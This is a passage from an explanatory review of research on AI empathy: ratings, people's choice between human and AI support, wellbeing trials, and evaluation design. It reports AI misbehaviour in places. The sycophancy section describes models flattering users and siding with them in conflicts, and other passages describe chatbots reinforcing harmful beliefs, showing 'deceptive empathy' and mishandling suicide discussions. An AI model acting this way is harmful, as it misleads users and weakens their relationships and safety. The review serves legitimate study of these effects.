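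Experts' ratings can also differ from those of recipients. One of Kumar and colleagues' four datasets came from the Bing Chat experiment and included recipients' own ratings. Agreement with those ratings was 0.33 for online workers and only 0.11 for experts. Barrett-Lennard had noted a similar gap between outside judges and clients in psychotherapy. A language model that closely imitates experts may therefore be a poor guide to whether people feel heard.

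The online workers' advantage over the experts may partly reflect more generous scoring. They gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 items, and recipients may be generous too. Weighted kappa counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If recipients score three replies 5, 6 and 7 and an expert scores them 3, 4 and 5, their scores are perfectly correlated, but weighted kappa is only 0.25. Comparing correlations would show whether the online workers could tell which replies had made people feel understood or were just as generous as the recipients.

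## Which source people choose when they know the author

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers chose whose reply each participant read. People looking for comfort usually choose for themselves, knowing whether they are writing to a person or a chatbot, and they do not always pick the source whose replies they rate higher.

### Two decks of cards

Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a series of situations and, for each one, draw a reply from one of two decks of cards, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants then read one of several replies the chosen source had written for that situation and rated it on seven-point scales. In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies and GPT-4o wrote the AI ones. Study 3 reused replies from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, where the human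 writers were selected amateurs and crisis responders.

In Study 4, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI would reply to each. For each participant, the researchers had another online participant reply to one situation assigned to a human and GPT-4o reply to one assigned to AI. Participants rated the replies to their situations about eight hours later.

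| Study | Participants | Chose human | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in feeling heard | AI's lead in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online adults | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | – | 0.61 |
| 2 | 196 students | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 195 students | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 148 online adults | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Participants chose humans more often in every study but rated the AI's replies higher, even when they could see the AI label. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

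AI's lead in empathy ratings fell from 0.83 points in Study 2 to 0.18 in Study 3, probably because the human replies were better. But the situations also changed, and half of those in Study 3 were happy. The share choosing humans rose by only about four percentage points, so choices seem to depend much less on the quality of the replies than ratings do. Study 4 supports this, since its participants made all their choices before reading any reply and chose humans about as often as participants who had been reading replies from both sources.

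The preference for humans is modest, and participants gave up nothing by picking either deck. Many probably tried both out of curiosity, and everyone in Study 2 drew from each deck at least once.

Cameron told Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that some subset of the population wants AI empathy. In studies 1 and 4, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. However, if every participant had the same preference for humans, about a fifth would have done so by chance. In Study 2, 16% did, compared with 17% expected by chance. The clearest sign of firm preferences is that five people in Study 1 and 13 in Study 3 never chose AI, far more than expected by chance. Nobody in either study always chose it.

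### Perceived effort

Participants also rated the responder's effort on a five-point scale. They saw more effort in the AI's replies in all four studies, which is somewhat at odds with Perry's effort-based explanation of the AI penalty.

Replies that seemed to take more effort still got higher empathy ratings, especially when they were human. In Study 2, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of empathy for a human reply and 0.59 for an AI reply. The slopes were closer in Study 3, at 0.78 and 0.62. In Study 4 they were 0.95 and 0.49, but the difference was not significant in that smaller sample (*p* = 0.066). AI's lead is therefore smallest among the replies that seem most effortful. Readers may give AI less credit for effort, or AI replies may already score so highly that they have little room to rise. The same person rated both the effort and the empathy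 of a reply, so a reader who found it moving may have rated it higher on both.

It is also unclear what participants meant by an AI's effort. They may have answered as if a person had written the text, or they may really have seen effort in it. People do read something like thought into a machine's behaviour. Washington Square News (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people rated identical chatbot answers as more useful and intelligent when they arrived more slowly. That experiment was not about empathy, though, and delay cannot explain the effort ratings in the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, because the replies were ready in advance.

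### Ratings of replies that people had asked for

The ratings in the two-deck task have a serious limitation, because participants rated only replies from the source they had just chosen. Each person's ratings of AI and human replies therefore come from different occasions. A participant might pick AI for a minor setback, which is easy to answer well, and a human for a father's death. Wenger and colleagues adjusted for some factors that could affect both choice and rating, but they could not adjust for factors they did not measure.

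Suppose a participant wants a human reply 58% of the time and an AI reply the rest of the time. They always give human replies 5 points, and they give AI replies 6 when they wanted AI and 5 when they wanted a human. In the task, where they get the source they choose, AI replies would score a full point higher than human ones. If the researchers assigned replies at random, the difference would be only 0.42. There would also be no paradox, since this participant never likes an AI reply better than a human one when they want a human.

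In Study 4, the paired comparison also leaves out people who chose the same source all six times, because they received only one reply. Of the 140 people who returned for the ratings, 119 rated replies from both sources.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, separated people's choice of chat partner from the partner they were assigned. Participants said whether they wanted to discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They were then assigned to one or the other, largely at random, for a five-minute text chat, and they knew which. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. The analysis covers 944 people.

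Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, AI did not score significantly higher on empathy, enjoyment or wish to continue. But those who got AI were 0.52 points more satisfied than those who got a human (*p* = 0.011), so the paper's claim that AI did better only among people who had chosen it is slightly too strong. If Shi and colleagues had given everyone the partner they chose, they would have seen only that AI scored 0.78 points higher on empathy, and could have mistaken this for a general advantage.

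Being paired with the source they wanted does not in itself seem to raise people's ratings. People paired with a human gave similar ratings whether or not they had wanted one. A language model that scored the transcripts also rated the AI as equally empathic towards people who had chosen it and people who had not. The simplest explanation is that people who like confiding in AI get more out of the same kind of reply.

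### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues, whose other experiments labeled AI replies as human or AI, also tested whether people would wait for a human reply. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, participants could get an AI reply immediately or wait for a human one, with waits of varying length. Those who waited expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI reply mainly wanted a fast response or were curious.

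Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply, while the other 60% took the chatbot's. It is unclear whether all of the 40% accepted a two-year wait or the figure combines waits of different lengths. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* mentions only "days or weeks". Either way, 40% is a large minority, so the result does not fit well with the summary in *AI-Generated Empathy* that people still prefer human empathy when they have to wait for it.

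A reply that arrives two years later can hardly comfort someone about last week's argument, so anyone who chose to wait that long either was not taking the choice seriously or wanted something besides comfort. Some participants even chose to wait just so that a human would read their story, without replying. Their choice cannot have depended on the quality of a reply, so it is the most direct evidence in these studies that people want another person to know what happened to them.

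### Why a higher rating need not decide the choice

People rate a reply after reading it, but they choose a source beforehand, based on expectations that can be wrong. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to the AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected. People who had chosen a human and got one found their partner 0.69 points less supportive than expected. Someone can therefore choose a human because they expect a better reply, then rate that reply lower than they would have rated an AI's.

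Others would want the human even if they knew that the AI's reply was better written. A clumsy note from a brother can mean more than a graceful one from a stranger, and Cameron says that he might give up some empathic quality to hear from someone he knows well. The humans in these studies were strangers, so closeness can explain only part of the preference. But the supplementary results of Wenger and colleagues suggest that people do notice a difference. AI replies did not reliably score higher than good human replies on how connected participants felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

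Fear of judgement makes people more likely to choose AI. Shi and colleagues found that people who chose AI expected it to be far less judgemental than a human, though they thought a human would be slightly more supportive. Those who chose a human expected both to be equally judgemental and the human to be much more supportive. The fear was partly misplaced, because people who talked to a human found their partner considerably less judgemental than they had expected.

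It may also explain why most participants in these experiments chose AI (75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2% in three samples), while those in the two-deck task tended to choose humans. A live conversation exposes a person to someone else's reactions in a way that a single written reply does not. Shi and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. The humans were strangers in both sets of studies, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the difference.

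Having the conversation changed what people wanted next. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues emphasise the pull towards AI, but the original choices suggest that much of this gap came from the human conversations:

| Partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
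| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Some people change their minds for no reason, which would tend to pull both groups towards an even split. The AI conversations may therefore have had more influence than the 2.4-point rise suggests. Even so, a five-minute chat with a stranger moved many people towards humans, although those who had wanted AI rated that chat as less empathic than others rated the AI.

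Over a longer period, preferences shifted towards AI. In a study run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (Participants answered separately about AI and humans, so the figures add up to more than 100%.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics but fell by 1.2 among those assigned impersonal ones, so familiarity with a chatbot does not seem to be enough to cause the shift. Cameron similarly reports that frequent AI users in the two-deck research were not noticeably more willing to choose AI empathy.

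### How many people turn to AI

Surveys give very different figures for emotional use of AI, largely because they count different things.

| Survey | Whom the percentage describes | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults under 30 | Emotional support | about 20% |
| Elon University, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any social or emotional use, including entertainment | 27% |
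| Hadar Shoval's study | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | nearly a third |

The first two rows come from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the third from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, and the last from Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026). The Elon and Pew figures are closer than they look because only 32% of the people in Elon's 27% had used AI to discuss their feelings, which is about 9% of adult internet users. In Hadar Shoval's study, almost half of the AI users in severe psychological distress had turned to AI for help.

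Elon's respondents show a split like the one in the two-deck task. Among these users, 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. But when asked whom they would rather talk with, 59% said friends and family, 11% said AI, and 27% valued both about equally.

Using a chatbot for emotional support is less direct evidence of preference than choosing between two decks, because the person someone would rather talk to may be unavailable. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. Using a chatbot also does not imply confidence that it helps. Younger Americans are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, yet in a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of adults under 30 said that chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness.

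## Whether replies rated as empathic help people

Whether researchers find that a chatbot's support helps someone depends on what they measure and when. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. Within minutes, she may judge the reply empathic, feel heard and grow calmer. Over the next few days, she may call her sister. Months later, the two may be closer, and she may be less lonely. The further an outcome is from the reply, the more it depends on other things, and the harder the reply's effect is to detect.

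Most of the evidence so far concerns the start of that sequence. It consists of empathy ratings from observers who didn't know the source of the replies, and reports of feeling heard from recipients who were told the source, correctly or incorrectly.

### Calmer after one message

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) summarises five studies with 1,233 participants, published in the journal *Emotion*. The researchers compared messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages that other participants had written. The messages responded to everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers didn't tell participants who had written the messages, though many guessed correctly. For anger and fear, participants found the chatbots' messages more supportive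 and felt better after reading them than after reading the human-written ones. For sadness, the two kinds of message worked equally well.

Neither the university's summary nor the abstract of an earlier four-study version, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, gives effect sizes, so the advantage could be large or slight. In that version, the main comparison of emotional improvement comes from 309 people, because the other studies classified the messages or tested explanations. The human writers were also study participants, not friends who knew the person.

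Adding or removing validation ("I totally understand why you feel sad") made no difference to how helpful the messages were. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or steps for seeing the event differently, improved people's emotions whether they came from a person or a chatbot. Validation is a standard part of the chatbot template, so the wording that makes a reply seem empathic may not change how the reader feels.

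Another set of experiments, with 3,740 participants, tested only reappraisal, which means offering another way to see a situation. For someone whose friend promised a birthday dinner and forgot, a reappraisal might be that the offer itself showed affection. In *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, third-party raters preferred GPT-4's reappraisals to those of trained people. The researchers used incentives to test whether people were not trying hard enough, and concluded that skill explained the gap. Sidik (2026), in *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences*, reports that raters judged GPT-4's reappraisals more effective than 80% of the human ones, and that the lead shrank once raters knew which came from AI. But these raters were observers, so they could only predict whether a reappraisal would comfort someone.

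Knowing that the helper is an AI can also reduce distress. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked employed Americans to imagine arriving late for a job in a bookstore and to listen to a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about it to a supposed helper and then all heard the same message of support. Some believed that the message came from an AI and others that it came from a coworker or, in Study 2 only, a hotline worker. In Study 3, 448 people described a bad encounter from their own lives and received one message from either GPT-3.5 Turbo or another person, and they knew which. The table gives standardised differences, where a negative number means that people felt less of something after AI support than after human support.

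| Feeling after the message | Study 1, label only | Study 2, label only | Study 3, real helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the helper's judgement | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| Negative emotion | −0.28 | −0.23 | not significant |
| Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.30 | not significant |
| Stress | −0.37 | −0.27 | not significant |

The results of the two label studies go in the opposite direction from those of Rubin and colleagues, whose participants felt better when they believed a person had replied. The situation may explain the difference, since a participant whose supervisor has just told them off for lateness has reason to worry that a coworker will agree with the supervisor. Raveendhran and Foulk also ran both label studies in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so participants would have based their ideas about AI helpers on little experience.

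Raveendhran and Foulk conclude that AI support improves wellbeing by lowering the fear of judgement. Study 3 complicates that, because the overall difference in distress has two parts:

overall difference = part that runs through fear + everything else

In Study 3, average distress did not differ detectably between people who got a real AI message and people who got a real human one. However, the part of the difference attributed to fear of judgement was negative (for anxiety, between −0.18 and −0.05 points on a five-point scale). Something else about the AI's messages may have raised distress by a similar amount. Or fear of judgement may not have caused the distress at all, since people rated both at the same moment and someone who is already anxious may worry more about being judged.

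Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, also found no clear difference between the AI and human labels. In the experiment, 279 people vented and received AI-written replies, which some of them believed a human had written. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts under both labels. But an experiment of this size would often miss a label effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation. And because everyone received replies, some of the relief may have come just from putting the problem into words.

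### Skill in therapy and recovery from illness

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could run a whole therapy session rather than send one soothing message. Dolan (2026) describes the study in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. The participants were 65 university students with mild or moderate distress, such as perfectionism or nerves about presentations. Each had one 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy with the chatbot. This therapy teaches people to identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A second model monitored the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move to the next phase of the session.

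Trained graduate students, who knew the therapist was an AI, then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a measure developed for human therapists. A score of 40 out of 66 counts as adequate, and the chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. It did better than human therapists on general skills such as expressing empathy and validating feelings, but worse on techniques specific to this therapy, including identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding clients to their own insights and adapting the method to the individual.

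The chatbot's overall adjusted average was 38.1, against 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies (*d* = −0.30), but the gap depends on which earlier studies are included. The chatbot scored a negligible 0.08 below the therapists in six studies of high methodological quality and 0.52 above those in five medium-quality studies. Therapists in the other six studies must therefore have scored much higher. The human scores also came from different clients and raters, so the comparison is better evidence of the chatbot's pattern of strengths and weaknesses than of its rank.

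Experience seems to help people notice the weaknesses. *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* reports on 103 sessions in which human therapists or chatbots treated AI-generated clients. The chatbots used more words, took fewer turns and were more positive. Skilled raters who were not told which sessions used a chatbot could reliably identify the AI therapist and disliked it, while unskilled raters under the same conditions could not reliably identify it. OrthoAtlanta's *AI Therapist?* describes another study, in which three licensed psychologists reviewed practice sessions between AI systems and trained peer counsellors. The psychologists found that the AI often ignored a person's background and sometimes reinforced harmful beliefs. They also objected to "deceptive empathy", meaning phrases such as "I understand" with no grasp of the emotion behind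 them.

As Herbener told Dolan, "good observable skill in delivering therapy is not the same as clinical effectiveness". To measure effectiveness, researchers have to follow patients. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on average in the Therabot group and by 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Users knew they were talking to a chatbot, yet rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists.

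This is good evidence that a chatbot built for therapy can help, but weak evidence about empathy, because people on a waiting list also miss out on the other things Therabot offers, such as exercises, attention and the expectation of getting better. A larger trial added a tougher comparison, face-to-face group therapy. According to The Washington Times (2026), Israeli researchers divided 995 distressed students between group therapy, a waiting list and an AI called Kai. Students who used Kai reported better results than either of the other groups for depression, anxiety, wellbeing and life satisfaction, but not for post-traumatic stress. Even here, the amount of support could matter more than its warmth, because members of a therapy group share a session while each user has a chatbot to themselves.

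### Weeks of ordinary use

Most people who confide in chatbots are not in treatment, and trials of everyday use have been less encouraging. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Even for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, the figure was 60%. But according to the paper's summary, these discussions produced no lasting gain in wellbeing compared with casual conversations.

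Daily conversation with a companion chatbot had similarly little effect in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking with the chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but their relationships did not change significantly.

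The month-long ChatGPT study whose 981 participants came to view AI more favourably for personal topics also measured loneliness and dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

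In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Longer use may not have caused these differences, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and those whose month was going badly may have talked for longer. The randomised comparisons show much smaller effects. Participants assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. The coefficients, 0.03 and −0.06, are tiny on scales of four and five points.

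The most informative trial varied the chatbot's warmth directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) created five versions of Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed experiences of their own and expressed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or government policy.

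| Outcome | Warm minus cold AI | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected (0 to 100) | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI (0 to 100) | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful (0 to 100) | +0.2, not significant | −4.3 |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant | −0.06 |

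People felt more understood by the warm versions and were in a slightly better mood right after talking to them (by 2.5 points), but after a month their emotional health was the same. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, rules out all but a trivial benefit. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, did not differ significantly either. People who discussed their emotions for a month ended up marginally worse off than those who discussed policy. In a non-randomised comparison with people who had talked to the AI only once, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same, so emotional conversations may have taken up time without doing harm.

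The warm AI's advantage in engagement also shrank over time. People found it more engaging than the cold one by 11 points in the first conversation, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and slightly faster with warm versions, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. The most appealing versions were moderately warm, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level.

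Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to like the AI less while wanting it more. This classification is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated. Chance overlap could therefore account for the 23%. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm AI rather than political ones with a cold AI, one more showed the pattern.

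### Flattery that earns good ratings

A reply can make matters worse even when its reader rates it highly. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users too readily or flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases. When the work appeared in *Science*, Myra Cheng said that "by default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong" (HealthDay, *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?*, 2026).

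Two experiments then measured how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit's verdict against them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering AI over eight rounds. The table shows how much the flattering AI changed answers on seven-point scales.

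| Answer | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The AI's replies were of high quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Knowing that they were dealing with an AI did not protect them. Personality and attitudes to AI made hardly any difference to the effects. The flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why its users were less inclined to apologise or change their behaviour.

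Both groups read or talked to an AI, so part of the difference could come from the non-flattering replies making people more conciliatory. The experiments also measured willingness to repair a relationship, which is not the same as apologising. And in a real conflict the user may sometimes be right, in which case refusing to apologise is not a failure. Even so, a developer who chose the model with the higher perceived quality would have chosen the one that left people surer of themselves and less willing to repair the relationship.

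A chatbot can sympathise with users without endorsing their side of a conflict. It can tell a woman who quarrelled with her sister that her anger makes sense without telling her that her sister was to blame. But sympathy and endorsement are easy to confuse, and lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues often overlooked the endorsement. Users may also steer a conversation towards agreement. Research by Pauw and colleagues, which Simply Psychology's *Dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation* summarises, suggests that people do this with each other. The research paper's title describes how people sharing their feelings draw out "desired (but not necessarily helpful) support".

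### Comfort as a benefit in itself

Some would say that a wellbeing questionnaire a month later is the wrong test for these trials, because feeling heard is good while it lasts, even if it doesn't solve the underlying problem. The Association for Psychological Science says AI can generate words that make people feel "understood, comforted, and less alone". A widower who writes to a chatbot at night, for example, may only want help getting through to morning.

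That argument holds only for comfort that does little harm. Flattering replies seem to act more like a painkiller that leads people to walk on a broken leg. The comfort also has to make people feel meaningfully better. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth raised people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100, and the benefit shrank with repetition. Their participants came from the general population, so someone in acute grief might gain more.

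In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton raises a different objection, that even clear benefits may not justify adopting empathic AI. Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that makes people feel better because they believe in it. A doctor who passes off a sugar pill as medicine may relieve a patient's pain, but many people would still object because the relief depends on a false belief. The same objection applies to a chatbot if its "I'm so sorry you're going through this" comforts a reader only because someone seems to be sorry.

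The placebo comparison fits best where somebody hides the AI's role. People who open ChatGPT know it is an AI, and their relief does not seem to depend on mistaking it for a person. In Hu's experiment, venting to a supposed AI worked about as well as venting to a supposed human, and in the bookstore scenario the AI label left people less distressed.

But people can know that a chatbot is a machine and still hold false beliefs about it. After a month with a warm AI, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues agreed more strongly that AI seems conscious (by 11.0 points out of 100) and that it really is conscious or has feelings (by 4.9 points), though most still did not believe the second claim. If those beliefs are mistaken, warm replies can create an illusion even when they are truthfully labelled as AI, and some of the comfort might later depend on that illusion. Whether that makes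 the comfort wrong depends partly on what it replaces. Like a sugar pill taken instead of a drug that works, a chatbot does most harm when someone uses it instead of ringing a friend.

### Ratings and later outcomes

None of these studies shows that perceiving more empathy in an AI's replies leaves people better off weeks later. The closest positive finding comes from one of the studies in *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, in which people who found a message more supportive also reported a greater immediate improvement in their emotions. But feeling better may also have led them to rate the message as more supportive.

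Psychotherapy research gives better reason to expect a link. Quartz (2026) describes an analysis by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients, in which a stronger bond between therapist and patient was one of the most consistent predictors of successful treatment. But that bond develops over many meetings in which the two can correct each other's misunderstandings, while a score for a single reply measures something much narrower. Recovery may also lead patients to think better of their therapists. The Therabot trial found both a strong bond and reduced symptoms, which is consistent with a link, but it compared Therabot only with a waiting list, so it cannot show that one caused the other.

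Kirk and colleagues tested this directly by randomly assigning some people to warmer versions of an AI, which made them feel more understood. Over a month, these people scored ten points higher on feeling understood but showed no detectable gain in emotional health. Another feature of the warm versions, such as their claims to have had personal experiences, might have done harm that cancelled a real benefit. The volunteers were also healthy, so they may have had little room to improve. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the replies that people rated higher left them less willing to mend a quarrel.

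## How to design a valid evaluation of supportive replies

When a company says its chatbot is good at emotional support, it could mean that the replies read as more empathic than a person's, that the chatbot supports users who know it is an AI, or that it leaves users better off. The first claim can be true while the other two are false, so each needs its own test.

| Claim | What participants hear about the author | Who rates | Comparison | Outcome |
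|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text reads as more empathic | Nothing, or the same label for every reply | Observers | Replies from people given the same task | Perceived empathy |
| The system supports users who know it is an AI | The truth | Recipients | Replies from people, truthfully labelled | Feeling heard |
| The system leaves users better off | The truth | Recipients, weeks later | Whatever users would otherwise have done | Wellbeing, loneliness, behaviour |

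The first claim is the easiest to test, but it still takes many ratings. Festor and colleagues used a simulation, which suggested that ratings of a text settle after about 15 judgements. With 100 texts and three label conditions, they needed 4,500 judgements, or 900 people rating five texts each. After exclusions they had about 2,975, roughly ten for each text under each label.

For the third claim, the hardest choice is what to compare the chatbot with. A chatbot that does better than a waiting list may do no better than a walk or a phone call to a friend, so a company should say which comparison it means.

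The claim should also state what users are expected to receive. Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers should specify whether people receive signs that they have been understood or signs of compassion. "Users feel understood" is much easier to test than "the chatbot is empathic".

### A trial of a deployed chatbot

Suppose a company wants to test the second claim for a chatbot already in use, and to follow users long enough to learn something about the third. It recruits adults who currently have a problem, such as a dispute with a landlord. Before learning who will reply, participants take an attention test, complete questionnaires on wellbeing and loneliness, and say whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI. That preference matters because Shi and colleagues found a clear AI advantage in perceived empathy only among people who had chosen AI.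 The company then randomly assigns participants to five groups.

| Who replies | What participants hear | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | An AI is replying | Five conversations in four weeks |
| Person | A person is replying | Five conversations in four weeks |
| Chatbot | A person is replying | One conversation |
| Person | An AI is replying | One conversation |
| Nobody | They will write about the problem | Five writing sessions in four weeks |

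The main comparison is between the chatbot and the human supporters when both are truthfully labelled. The two mislabelled groups make it possible to separate the effect of the actual source from the effect of the label in the first conversation. Participants in these groups have only one conversation and learn the truth immediately afterwards. The writing group controls for the possibility that putting a problem into words brings some relief even without a reply.

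To give the human supporters a fair chance, the company should recruit several dozen of them, pay them for their time, tell them to be supportive and let them see all of a participant's earlier messages. Everybody, including the chatbot, writes up to 150 words per message. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs nearly four minutes for that, so each reply appears after ten minutes, whoever wrote it. The software has to enforce the word limit, because Gueorguieva and colleagues gave their models the same limit and GPT-4 Turbo still averaged 234 words.

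These rules remove the long answers and instant replies that real users get. A small extra group could use the chatbot at its normal speed and length to measure how much these features matter. Otherwise, the company should test the product as users encounter it, including the instructions it adds behind the scenes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely dealt with this by changing such instructions on claude.ai. Testing the models without those changes would not have shown how they respond to claude.ai users.

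Each conversation should run for several turns, because some failures only appear after the first reply. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with chatbots on topics of their own. One participant was worried about making progress on several projects, and the chatbot listed seven suggestions. When the participant called this "kind of overwhelming", the chatbot apologised and listed three more, a failure that a test of single replies would have missed. The participant found the empathy superficial.

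Participants in that study rated each chatbot reply after the conversation ended. When they had marked at least one reply as poor, their overall empathy rating was 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. The poor reply may not have caused all of that difference, since someone who disliked the whole conversation would probably mark individual replies down too. Still, a company should report both the average rating and how many conversations contained a poor reply.

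The main outcome is feeling heard, measured with the six ratings from the Bing Chat experiment. Participants also rate three statements for each component of empathy, worded to make sense under either label. For example, "The responder understood how I felt" works for a person or an AI, unlike "the system understood me." Averaging several statements cancels some of the random error. If one statement has a reliability of 0.6, the average of three similar statements has a reliability of 0.82. To detect a true difference of 0.30 standard deviations, a study would then need about 215 people per group instead of about 290.

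One week and one month after the last conversation, participants in the truthful and writing groups repeat the wellbeing and loneliness questionnaires. They also report what they did, such as whether they spoke to the landlord and how often they saw friends, and say how hard it would be to give up the chatbot. The company should also follow up people who stopped taking part, because users who dislike a chatbot have more reason to leave. In the study by Suh and colleagues, only 109 of the 197 people who completed the first survey finished the study.

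The analysis must also keep people who hated the replies, because an evaluation needs to detect extreme dissatisfaction. Zhao dropped anyone whose rating was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, following the rule in the original study by Rubin and colleagues. When the average is close to 9 out of 10, only low ratings can be that far away. The published averages imply that the rule removed nine people under the AI label and four under the human label, who had given scores of about 2. It also reduced the gap between the labels from 0.91 points to 0.70.

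### Disagreement and danger

People tend to rate flattering replies higher, so recipients are poor judges of replies that ought to disagree with them. The trial needs a separate set of written cases for which the team has decided beforehand what a good reply should challenge. For example, a user says a colleague "betrayed" them by reporting a mistake in a customer's medication order, and asks for help with an angry email. A good reply recognises the user's humiliation but says the colleague had to report the mistake.

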